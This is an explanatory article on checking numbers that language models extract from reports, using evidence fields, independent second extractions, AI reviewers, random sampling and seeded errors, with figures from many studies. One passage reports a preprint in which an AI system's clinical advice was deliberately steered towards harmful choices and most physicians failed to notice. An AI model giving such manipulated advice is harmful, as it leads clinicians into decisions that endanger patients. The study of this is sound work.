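The analyst probably spends much of the 30 seconds it takes to look up a sales figure finding the right page, row and column. The language model has already processed the report, but the table includes only the number. If the analyst also asks the model where the number came from and how the report labels it, some plausible errors become visible.

| What to ask for | An error it can expose |
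|---|---|
| The page and a short, exact quotation | A changed digit: 5,742 next to a quotation that contains 5,472 |
| The row and column labels as printed | A misplaced value: a figure for 2025 next to the printed label "2024" |
| The unit as printed, next to any converted value | A wrong scale: "million dollars" next to "in thousands of dollars" |
| "Not stated" if the source has no answer | A guess, such as "full-time equivalents" where the report says only "Employees: 40" |
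| A message in place of a value if the text is malformed | A garbled "5.4.72" that a program would otherwise turn into 5.472 |

### One record before and after

Suppose an analyst asks for a company's sales abroad in 2025, in millions of dollars. The report gives the figure as 5,472 in thousands, so the correct answer is 5.472. The model mistakenly takes the 2024 figure and doesn't convert it to millions.

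| Field | Number only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Sales abroad, 2025, million dollars | Sales abroad, 2025, million dollars |
| Value | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Page and table | | Page 41, "Sales by market" |
| Row label as printed | | "Sales" |
| Column labels as printed | | "2024", "Abroad" |
| Unit as printed | | "In thousands of dollars" |
| Quotation | | "Sales 3,100 5,472 2,950 5,200" |
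| End of financial year | | Not stated |

The value is wrong in both records, but in the second a reader can see both mistakes without opening the report. The analyst can also sort all 100 companies by the printed year and look at every entry that isn't 2025, which takes a few minutes. The quotation helps less than the labels here because it contains all four sales figures but none of the headings. For a number from a table, the model should quote the heading lines too.

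The output should also show why a cell is empty, for example because the model found two conflicting numbers. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps physicists at a US government laboratory trace published measurements to their data. The system notes which fields are missing and why a record can't be used yet, for example because of an unsupported unit. In a synthetic test, the user gave a material's manganese fraction as 0.4, but the figure's label gave 0.5. The system kept both values as possibilities and reported the conflict.

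The analyst can check a "not stated" answer by asking the model to list the pages it searched and seeing whether they include the notes to the accounts, where companies often put definitions.

### False pages and misfiled quotations

A language model can get a page number wrong as easily as a sales figure. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families answer questions about multi-page documents and cite a page for each claim. A program then picked out claims that contained the right answer but cited a page not known to support it. The share of these apparent errors ranged from 44.7% to 61.2%, depending on the model.

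Two people reviewed the 914 of 2,468 apparent errors where at least one automatic checker had disagreed with the label. They found that the cited page did support the claim in 450 cases, and they couldn't agree on another 109. Excluding both groups left 1,909 errors, though no checker had disputed most of these, and people had reviewed only a sample of 50 of the undisputed cases. If the same proportion of each model's apparent errors were excluded, the range would fall to about 35% to 47%.

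These claims contained the right answer, so a wrong page number would mainly waste a reviewer's time. A wrong answer with a convincing page number is worse. Qian and colleagues consider a fabricated claim with a plausible citation more dangerous than one with no citation.

A program can catch some false citations by searching the report for the quotation. Jacobson and colleagues' system classifies each quotation as found in the cited passage, found elsewhere in the paper, approximately matched or not found. For numbers, the program should require every digit to match. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a tool that compares each cell with the source by approximate matching and shows the strength of the match. By one common measure, 5,742 and 5,472 are 80% similar, because four of their five characters match in order.

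Jacobson and colleagues point out that even an exact quotation can be in the wrong field. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract passages from policy documents, nearly a third belonged under a different heading. Only three of about 180 came from the wrong document. Headings such as "strengths" and "opportunities" leave more room for judgement than "sales abroad", so numbers may be put in the wrong field much less often.

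Qian and colleagues also built a checker in which language models compare each claim with an image of the cited page. It classified about 93% of 928 test citations correctly, compared with 84% to 91% for versions given only the page's text. But it rejected 9% to 10% of the correct citations, which would mean about 180 to 190 false alarms in a table of 2,000 correct citations.

### Stopping when the input is malformed

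A program that receives "5.4.72" can stop and show a message, or it can ignore the second decimal point and record 5.472. Ignoring the point hides the error, because 5.472 looks like a plausible number. *Unreliable numbers* (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015) compares ways of handling such input on devices where people type numbers, such as calculators and hospital drug pumps. It cites earlier laboratory work suggesting that people enter about 3.5% of numbers incorrectly without noticing.

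The researchers simulated 100 million entries on each of eight designs. The simulated user sometimes repeated, omitted, swapped, replaced or added a key. The researchers varied how often the user tried to correct a slip, and counted an entry as wrong if the final number differed from the intended one.

| Design | How it handles input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ignores extra decimal points, and its delete key removes only digits | Wrong numbers remain even if the user tries to correct every slip |
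| B | Ignores extra decimal points, but its delete key works | Same problem as A |
| C | Records every key and rejects malformed numbers | Safer than A and B |
| N | Has no delete key, so the user must clear the number and start again | Slightly safer than C |
| D | Blocks numbers with a repeated key until the user enters them again | Safer than C and N |
| E | Rejects numbers that break a medication-safety institute's rules for writing doses | Safer than C and N |
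| F | Same as E, but the user always retypes the number correctly | Safer than C and N |
| G | Requires the number to be within a factor of five of the intended one | Safer than C and N |

Suppose a nurse entering 5.2 presses the decimal point twice, notices, and presses delete once. Design B ignored the second point, so delete removes the only one recorded, and the device shows 52 once the nurse types the 2. On design A, delete removes the 5. On design C, delete removes the extra point, and the nurse gets 5.2. If the nurse hadn't noticed the mistake, design C would have rejected "5..2" as malformed. Designs A and B were common commercial designs, and the iPhone calculator of the time used B.

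A simulation can rank designs more easily than it can predict how many errors people will make. The results for F and G are better than real users would get, because real users make mistakes when they retype a number, and a real device has no access to the number they intended. But the ranking stayed the same however often the simulated user corrected slips, so A and B would be poor choices even for very careful people.

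A message also has to stay visible. Thimbleby and colleagues' eye-tracking experiments found that people look more at the keyboard than at the display, so they can easily miss a brief warning. In one of their examples, a person using an iPhone calculator leaves out a digit and so divides by zero. The calculator shows an error, but the person keeps typing and ends up with 10 instead of about 11.43.

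An extraction program should therefore put the message in the cell itself, for example "unreadable: 5.4.72, page 41". If the message appears only in a log, the analyst may see a blank, and a later step may fill it with a zero. The program can still process the other 1,999 cells, but it should stop if the fault affects all of them, for example if a report is missing half its pages.

### Marking doubtful passages

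A system can also mark values that may be wrong. MIT and the consulting company Accenture tested this in a field experiment, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Accenture's research staff wrote two summaries of company profiles, using drafts from ChatGPT. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives the number of participants as 140 in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*.

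One group saw the drafts without marks. A second saw likely errors in orange and a list of omissions in blue. A third also saw purple marks on text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt and other sources.

| | No marks | Errors and omissions marked | Probably correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | | No significant increase | 43% |
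| Extra time, second summary | | No significant increase | 61% |

People without marks also missed more errors than people with marks, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The marks therefore helped much less with errors than with omissions, perhaps because an omission leaves nothing in the text to notice.

The purple marks took up time without any clear benefit, though readers may still like them. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be true, and they found answers easier to check with it. But people's impressions are a poor guide to what they catch. In the Accenture experiment, all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for.

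The marks in that experiment were probably better than those of a real tool, because people had helped make them. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested marks based on a language model's own probabilities. First, 90 people compared pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. AI search cut the average time per comparison from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and both groups were right more than 90% of the time on the easy comparisons.

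In the last comparison, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down. Of the people using it, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search, but the two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool based on an older model, GPT-3. One group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the remaining numbers in green. In the difficult comparison between two cars, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, 26% of people chose the right car without marks, 53% with red marks only, and 58% with both colours.

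The marks helped because people asked follow-up questions. Among those who began the difficult comparison with one question covering both cars, the 31 people with marks asked 15 useful follow-up questions. Only two of the 19 people without marks asked any. These questions took some extra time.

The experiment was a favourable test of the method because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the difficult comparison, so asking a second question usually led to the right answer. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. Another limitation is that a model's probability measures how expected a number is, so a number copied accurately from the wrong column may well appear in green.

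### Unmarked errors and too many warnings

A reviewer may assume an unmarked value is correct. The Accenture experiment included unmarked errors, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report separately how many of them each group found. Spatharioti and colleagues don't report this for their experiment either. *HoT* (2025), a study of answers that highlight the facts they rely on, cites an earlier finding that good highlights save readers time, while poor ones make readers less accurate.

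Programs that mark errors automatically can miss most of them. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewing programs on 115 scientific papers, each with one planted error. The best program found 27% of the errors and often overlooked numerical inconsistencies. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), language models found up to 50% of factual errors but at most 18% of contextual ones, so a lack of marks is weaker evidence against contextual errors than against factual ones.

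Suppose a program marks 27% of the ten plausible errors in the analyst's table, and the analyst looks up every marked value and catches 90% of the errors among them. The analyst would find 2.4 errors without reading anything else, compared with two in an ordinary read-through. Marks like these are therefore a reasonable replacement for skimming, but a poor one for checking every cell against the source reports, which would find nine errors.

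Marking more values catches more errors but also produces more false alarms, and people learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong, as the staff at UCSF did with the overdose alerts. By the earlier formula, a 30-second source check of a marked value is worthwhile even if only one marked value in 280 is wrong. But at that rate, there is an 84% chance that the first 50 marks are all false alarms, and an analyst who checks them all and finds no errors may stop taking the marks seriously.

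Some rules create this problem by design. Thimbleby and colleagues' design D makes people enter 100 twice because it contains two zeros in a row. In the analyst's table, a rule against any two identical digits in a row would stop about 27% of four-digit numbers if their digits were random. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole reports MIT researcher Renée Gosline's advice to add such obstacles only where the risk calls for them. For the analyst, this could mean marking doubtful values of total sales, which a lender will rely on, and leaving less important columns unmarked.

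### When the extra reading is worth the time

The added evidence takes time to read, especially if it is long. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with either passages from a search or an explanation by ChatGPT. Each claim took them 2.53 minutes with the passages and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, and their accuracy was similar (73% and 74%). Both kinds of help made them more accurate than no help. A one-line quotation should take far less time to read than a set of passages.

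A shorter passage also has to be the right one. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared passages that a program had identified as the basis for an answer with passages from an ordinary search. The eight participants said that the program's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, much more often than the search passages. One complained that the search passages looked "more like a search result" and didn't explain the answer.

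Suppose the analyst needs 10 seconds to compare a value with the labels, unit and quotation next to it, and 30 seconds to look it up in the report. In four hours, the analyst can check 1,440 cells the first way or 480 the second. If plausible errors are spread evenly, the 1,440 cells contain about 7.2 of them and the 480 cells about 2.4. Looking values up in the report would catch about 2.2 errors if it finds 90% of those present. Comparing values with the adjacent evidence would catch more if it finds at least 31% of the 7.2 errors.

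Whether it does depends mainly on how often the model's labels and quotations are right. The analyst can have a program search for the quotations first, then open the report wherever the program can't find one or the labels don't match the request.

Ten seconds of the analyst's time cost about $0.17. With 0.5% of values wrong and a missed error costing $200, reading the evidence pays if it raises the detection rate from 20% to at least 37%. If a missed error costs $2,000, a gain of two percentage points is enough. If it costs $5, reading the evidence would cost more than it saved, even if the analyst caught every error. The analyst could still ask for the evidence in columns where errors cost that little, leave it unread, and use it later if somebody questions a number.

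## Comparing the output with a second, independent result

A second extraction can expose an error even when the wrong value looks plausible. If one system gives a company's sales abroad as 5,742 and another gives 5,472, both numbers look normal, but a spreadsheet can flag the mismatch. The analyst then opens the report to see which number is right. Double entry by people works for the same reason. The second extraction is independent if the person or system doing it hasn't seen the first result.

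A comparison can even reveal an error in a source. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist in Hangzhou, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. The predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a widely used reference database. Pios assumed the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found the errors in the database. Modern reference works had also copied some inaccurate measurements from century-old studies, so comparing two of them might have shown perfect agreement despite the errors.

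A mismatch shows only that at least one of the results is wrong. Qazinform also reports that SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from papers at a 2026 machine learning conference. Among 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. An agent that fails to reproduce a claim may have found a mistake in the paper or made one itself, so someone still has to check which happened.

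### How many errors two systems share

Suppose two systems each get 1% of the 2,000 values in a table wrong, or 20 values each. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about a given value is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The expected number of such values in the whole table is 0.2, and even then the comparison misses the error only if both systems give the same wrong value. But if 30% of each system's errors are identical to the other's, the comparison misses six wrong values.

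| | 30% of errors identical | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cells where the systems differ | 28 | About 40 |
| Errors of the first system exposed | 14 | Almost 20 |
| Wrong values that pass as agreement | 6 | At most 0.2 |
| Share of cells where the systems agree | 98.6% | About 98.0% |

The middle column assumes that the two systems' other errors, 14 each, fall in different cells. The analyst can look up all 28 mismatches in 14 minutes, at 30 seconds each.

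The systems agree more often when they share errors, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the values are right. To find out how many errors the systems share, the analyst has to compare some of the matching values with the reports.

In general, the number of wrong values that pass is

n·e·s

where n is the number of values, e is the first system's error rate, and s is the share of its errors that the second system repeats exactly. The second system's own error rate isn't in the formula. If it got 5% of the values wrong instead of 1%, and still repeated six of the first system's errors, the analyst would have 108 cells to look up instead of 28, but no more errors would pass. A mediocre second system can therefore be useful if it makes different mistakes.

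A third system could settle the mismatches by majority vote, but two of the three might give the same wrong value. With only 28 cells to look up, a vote would save the analyst very little time.

How often two systems make the same error probably depends on the kind of error. Two systems that misread a digit independently will seldom produce the same wrong number, though both may read a smudged 6 as an 8. When a system takes a value from the wrong cell, it usually takes it from a neighbouring one, so there are far fewer possible wrong answers, and both systems may misread the same merged heading. If a report doesn't state its scale, two models that both default to thousands will always agree on the scale, even when it is wrong.

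Two systems can also make the same error because the document was damaged before they received it. If both read the same converted text, both lose the layout of the original page. If both read a scan from one of the faulty Xerox machines, both will find a clear 8 where the paper had a 6. The analyst can reduce the risk of shared errors by giving the second system the original file and choosing a model from another developer.

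### Two studies of paired extraction

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight studies, 384 in all. The studies covered young patients who needed a second operation to reconstruct a knee ligament. Both models received the same instructions, and neither had access to the other's output. Two medical students created the reference data by extracting the values separately and resolving their differences, and an orthopaedic resident checked the result.

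The resident then graded the models' answers. The table shows how the grades coincided.

| | Gemini correct | Gemini partly correct | Gemini incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 correct | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 partly correct | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 incorrect | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on one or two fields (25 × 21 / 384), but both were wrong on 15. Comparing the models would have exposed all 25 of GPT-5.2's errors if their answers differed on all 15 of those fields, but only ten if their answers matched on all 15.

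Comparing the outputs can also miss faults in the 28 fields that both models got partly right. Most of the faults in the study were omissions of minor details, and a program finds no mismatch between two answers that omit the same details.

The shared faults clustered in a few documents. One study accounted for six of the 15 fields that both models got wrong, and another for 11 of the 28 that both got partly right. Agreement between models may therefore be least reliable in the documents that are hardest to read. Some of the 15 apparent errors could also be mistakes in the reference data, like those that Kosuri and colleagues found.

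Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in their table add up to 339 (88.3%). Either figure is what a reviewer could achieve by always choosing the better answer. A reviewer who looks only at mismatches will miss the fields where both models gave the same wrong answer.

The second extraction cost very little. GPT-5.2 processed all eight studies for $1.97, about half a cent per field, and Gemini did so for $1.25, about a third of a cent per field. At those prices, a second extraction of the analyst's 2,000 cells would cost $7 to $10. Annual reports can be much longer than medical papers, which would raise the cost.

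An earlier pair of systems shared far fewer errors. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, with Elicit, an AI research tool. Each system made 90 extractions from 30 articles. ChatGPT made 14 errors and Elicit made 10, including incomplete answers.

ChatGPT and Elicit erred at the same point four times, but only once in the same way, when both left out the change scores from one study. Comparing their outputs would therefore have exposed 13 of ChatGPT's 14 errors and nine of Elicit's ten. If their errors were independent, they would have erred at the same point once or twice. Four is somewhat more than that, but the numbers are too small to conclude much.

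All four shared points were in tables, whereas most of the errors that only ChatGPT made were in running text. The analyst's figures also come from tables, so 13 out of 14 may be too optimistic for them.

The two studies used different documents and graded the answers differently, so they don't show that newer models share more errors. It would make sense if newer models did, because easy cases stop causing errors as models improve, and the cases that remain may be hard for every model. Comparing two systems could then become less useful even as both become more accurate.

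Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that an AI tool replace one of the two people who normally extract data for a systematic review. The person replaced would instead resolve any differences between the tool and the other person. A person and a model probably share fewer errors than two models do, though an unclear label such as "number of employees" can mislead both. Whoever resolves a difference should start from the label in the source, because choosing the number that looks better would reduce the comparison to a read-through.

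### Reviewers who have seen the first answer

Someone who checks an answer while looking at it can be influenced by it, so their judgement is not an independent second result. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases from neurological intensive care, along with advice from an AI system. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

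Deliberately harmful advice is a severe test, and the study hasn't passed peer review. But it shows how much a second opinion can depend on the first. If a reviewer repeated 49% of a system's errors, s in the formula would be 0.49, and about ten of the system's 20 wrong values would pass. A second extractor should therefore receive a table with only the row and column labels filled in.

Two people may also not be independent if they consult the same system. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports that two Italian researchers, Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, submitted a paper to an international journal and received two identical reviews. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI. The editor agreed to disregard the reviews and find new reviewers. If the wording had differed slightly, the editor might have thought that two experts had independently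 agreed.

Running the same model twice can expose an error that the model makes only sometimes, but not one that it makes every time. Similarly, one of the Xerox scanners altered the same digits on every pass.

### The 2008 peer-review experiment and its repetition with AI

A model can review the finished output and report anything that seems wrong, instead of extracting the values again. Most of the evidence for how well this works comes from tests on scientific papers in which researchers have planted errors. In many of these tests, the model is asked for a peer review, the report an expert writes before a journal decides whether to publish.

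Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%). Short training made little difference. They most often found biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that isn't random.

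In autumn 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues posted a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, that repeats the experiment with 15 language models. According to GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, the human reviewers found 27% of the planted errors, while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, GPT-6 Luna found 86%, and even the weakest model found more than half. The models took an average of 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per review. The human reviewers' 27% is slightly below the averages for major errors, perhaps because it includes minor ones.

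The models might have seen the old papers, or discussions of them, during training, so the researchers also tested them without internet access on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. Detection rates reached 99%. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that these papers contained the same 14 types of error and that two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges and the winning model come from Anthropic. The fixed key limits favouritism, but the judges could still misread some reviews in the same way.

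The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where the researchers had planted none. Some of these may be real faults that were already in the papers. The fault the models reported most often in the unaltered papers, including some from leading medical journals, was that the results didn't sufficiently support the conclusions.

The comparison with people is partly unfair. The reviewers in 2008 were not told to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection to *Science*, noting that a language model continues checking after it finds such a flaw. The models also apply current standards for conducting a trial, some of which were not common in 2008.

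Stopping early probably doesn't explain the whole gap. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. The second group found fewer errors overall, even though they had no decisive flaw to stop at.

For the analyst, a more important limitation is that the planted errors were methodological. A model can use general knowledge of how trials should assign patients to recognise biased randomisation from the paper alone, but no amount of accounting knowledge would let it detect from a table alone that 5,742 should be 5,472.

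### Tests with much lower detection rates

Other tests of AI reviewers have given far worse results. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether models could check clinical trial reports against CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines. The models identified well-reported items but couldn't reliably detect missing information or methodological flaws.

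For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reviewed the papers. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures.

| Test | Models | Planted errors | Detection rate | False alarms |
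|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust and colleagues | 15 models, many of them recent | Methodological errors in clinical trials | 53–99% | 14–29% of cases without a planted error |
| Alharbi, ordinary review | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | Contradictions and invalid claims in AI papers | 12.1% | Not given |
| Alharbi, told to cross-check | Same | Same | 22.2% | Not given |
| *ProReviewer* | A trained 8-billion-parameter model | Logical errors in scientific papers | 27% | About 16% of audited review points had faulty support |

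Two people checked 120 points in *ProReviewer*'s reviews, and the last figure is the share of the program's comments that failed. Rust and colleagues' figure is a share of cases without a planted error, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Part of the difference in detection comes from the models used. Alharbi used one model from 2024 and another of a similar age, and *ProReviewer* is much smaller than the leading models. But size alone isn't enough, since competing systems built on a 397-billion-parameter model found only 15% to 21% of the same errors.

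The type of error probably matters as much. In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims when it had only the text. One example is an improvement described as significant with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. A reader can see that mistake in a single sentence. Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the paper, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the summary and 2.25 times in the results. Qwen found only 1% of these. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising.

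These models had the same difficulty as a person doing a read-through. They found some errors that looked wrong on their own, but missed most of those they could recognise only by comparing two places. They found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text. When given only the text, half their reviews described figures they had not received.

Instructions also matter, as the rise from 12.1% to 22.2% shows. Like the people in 2008, the models that wrote the ordinary reviews had not been asked for a complete list of errors. *ProReviewer* counted an error as found only if the final review listed it among the weaknesses. The program sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the review, so its detection rate understates how many errors it noticed.

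Alharbi varied the model, the type of error and the instructions, but tested only two models, on papers from one conference. In Rust and colleagues' test, which used other models, papers and errors, even the weakest model found more than twice the share of errors that Alharbi's models found after being told to cross-check. Comparing the two tests can't show how much each difference contributed to this gap, so it is unwise to apply the 96% to another kind of document or error.

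Planted errors also differ from real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, made 1,164 altered versions of 257 papers, each with a contradiction written by a language model. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which could make them easier to find than real mistakes. The reviewing systems also found contradictions of a paper's main claims more often than contradictions of minor details, and a single wrong sales figure among 2,000 is closer to a minor detail.

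AI reviewers also find real errors. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to a 2026 machine learning conference, 35% said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, according to Qazinform. Such a survey can't measure how many errors both the tool and the authors missed.

Ratings of whole reviews are even less informative about error detection. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with those of well-paid human experts. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of their comparisons, which covered ten pairs. The editors judged the quality of the reviews, and nobody had planted errors for the reviewers to find. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push research towards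 uniform arguments. If many journals relied on one model, an error it regularly missed could get through at all of them.

### Asking a model to review or to extract again

An AI reviewer can find errors that two extractions share, but its false alarms take time to check. Suppose a model finds 96% of the 20 wrong values in the analyst's table and wrongly flags 14% to 29% of the 1,980 correct ones. These rates come from a very different task and are only illustrative. The analyst would have to look up about 300 to 590 cells, taking two and a half to five hours, to find 19 errors. Comparing two extractions that share 30% of their errors would find 14 errors after 28 look-ups.

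A model might raise fewer false alarms when checking simple numbers than when checking trial methods, but it might also be much worse at detecting errors. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues gave a model both a table and its sources, it missed every exchange of rows and columns. With four hours available, the analyst should first have the model extract the values again without showing it the table, then look up any mismatches in the sources. The analyst can spend the remaining time on cells where the two results agree but are likely to share an error, such as figures under merged headings or in reports that don't clearly state their scale.

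## Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose the analyst has read through the table and corrected two plausible errors. There may have been only two, or the review may have missed most of them. If r is the number of errors found and d is the detection rate, the number still in the table is about

r·(1 − d)/d

For two errors found, this gives very different answers:

| Detection rate | Estimated errors left |
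|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 5% | 38 |

A short list of corrections can come from a good table or from a poor review. The analyst can find out which by checking a random sample of cells against the reports, or by measuring the review's detection rate with planted errors or a second reviewer.

### Random source checks

Suppose that all ten plausible errors are still in the table. The analyst has a spreadsheet pick 100 of the 2,000 cells at random and looks each one up, which takes 50 minutes. These are the possible results:

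| Errors in the sample | Chance | Estimate for the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 20 |
| 2 | 7% | 40 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 60 or more |

None of these estimates is right, because each error in the sample counts as 20 in the table. The most likely result is a sample with no errors, which might persuade the analyst that the table has none.

Surgeons face the same problem when a new technique has caused no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that Hanley, a Canadian statistician, published in 1983. If a share p of the values is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

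p = 3/n

If an analyst checks a random sample of n entries and finds no errors, the rule of three says the analyst can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. After 100 checks with no errors, the limit is 3%, or 60 errors in a table of 2,000 entries. Lowering it to 0.5%, or ten errors, takes 600 checks with no errors, which is five hours' work at 30 seconds per check.

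The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. Here 600 cells are 30% of the table, and a more exact calculation shows that about 520 would be enough. But if the table has ten errors, a sample of that size will probably contain two or three, and the analyst will have to estimate the error rate from those instead.

The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error. If the analyst notices only 90% of the wrong values when looking them up, the limit rises to 3/(0.9·n), and the number of clean checks needed to reach the same limit rises from 600 to 667. If the analyst compares digits but never looks at the scale, even 2,000 clean checks provide no evidence of whether the scales are right.

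Choosing cells in groups can make a sample much weaker than its size suggests. Opening five reports and checking all 20 cells from each would be quicker than opening a different report for almost every cell. But if the model made all ten errors in one company's row, a random choice of five companies would miss that row 95% of the time.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Robert Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that using such a limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. If the analyst put 3% into the earlier formula for what a source check is worth, the check would seem worth $4.16 per value instead of $0.69.

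They recommend combining the sample with what is already known. Suppose 200 checks of earlier tables from the same system found one error. Adding 100 clean checks from the current table gives a rate of one in 300, or six to seven errors in that table. This only makes sense if the earlier tables were similar and nobody has changed the model or its instructions. Without such knowledge, estimating the number of errors still requires choosing a starting assumption. After 100 clean checks, two standard choices would give average estimates of about ten errors and about 20.

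### Seeded errors

A seeded error is one that somebody deliberately adds to an output to measure how many such errors reviewers find. Gerald Weinberg suggested seeding errors in computer programs in his 1971 book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, mainly to train and motivate programmers. He thought they would search harder if they knew the program contained errors that somebody else had put there. He took the idea from radar stations, where artificial signals kept operators alert during long, uneventful shifts. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar method for testing the reliability of programs.

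If somebody plants S errors, and the reviewers find s of them along with r real errors, the estimated number of real errors is

r·S/s

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) includes an exercise in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The formula gives 300 real faults in total, so 81 remain.

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the analyst's table, and the analyst finds six of them plus three real errors. The detection rate is about 30%, so the table had about ten real errors, and about seven remain. But 20 planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 15% to 52%, which puts the total between six and 21 real errors. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the analyst could easily have found one or five real errors at the same detection rate.

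The formula works only if the seeds are as hard to find as the real errors. If the analyst finds 60% of the seeds but only two of the ten real errors, the estimate will be about three errors in total, with one remaining, when eight actually remain. Blank cells would make especially bad seeds because they are easy to spot. The colleague should swap digits, copy numbers from the neighbouring column and change the scale of a company's sales figures, then calculate a separate detection rate for each type of error.

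*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested how well error seeding works in software. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programmers' own errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, but the planted ones varied in difficulty. A detection rate based on a few planted errors therefore depends partly on which ones someone chose to plant.

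### Seeded threats in airport baggage

Many airports insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of baggage, and tell the screeners afterwards whether they found them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these threats. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated 600 of the images and considered 34% of them unrealistic.

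In some pictures, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common when the computer had added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag or suitcase (8%). The researchers conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find.

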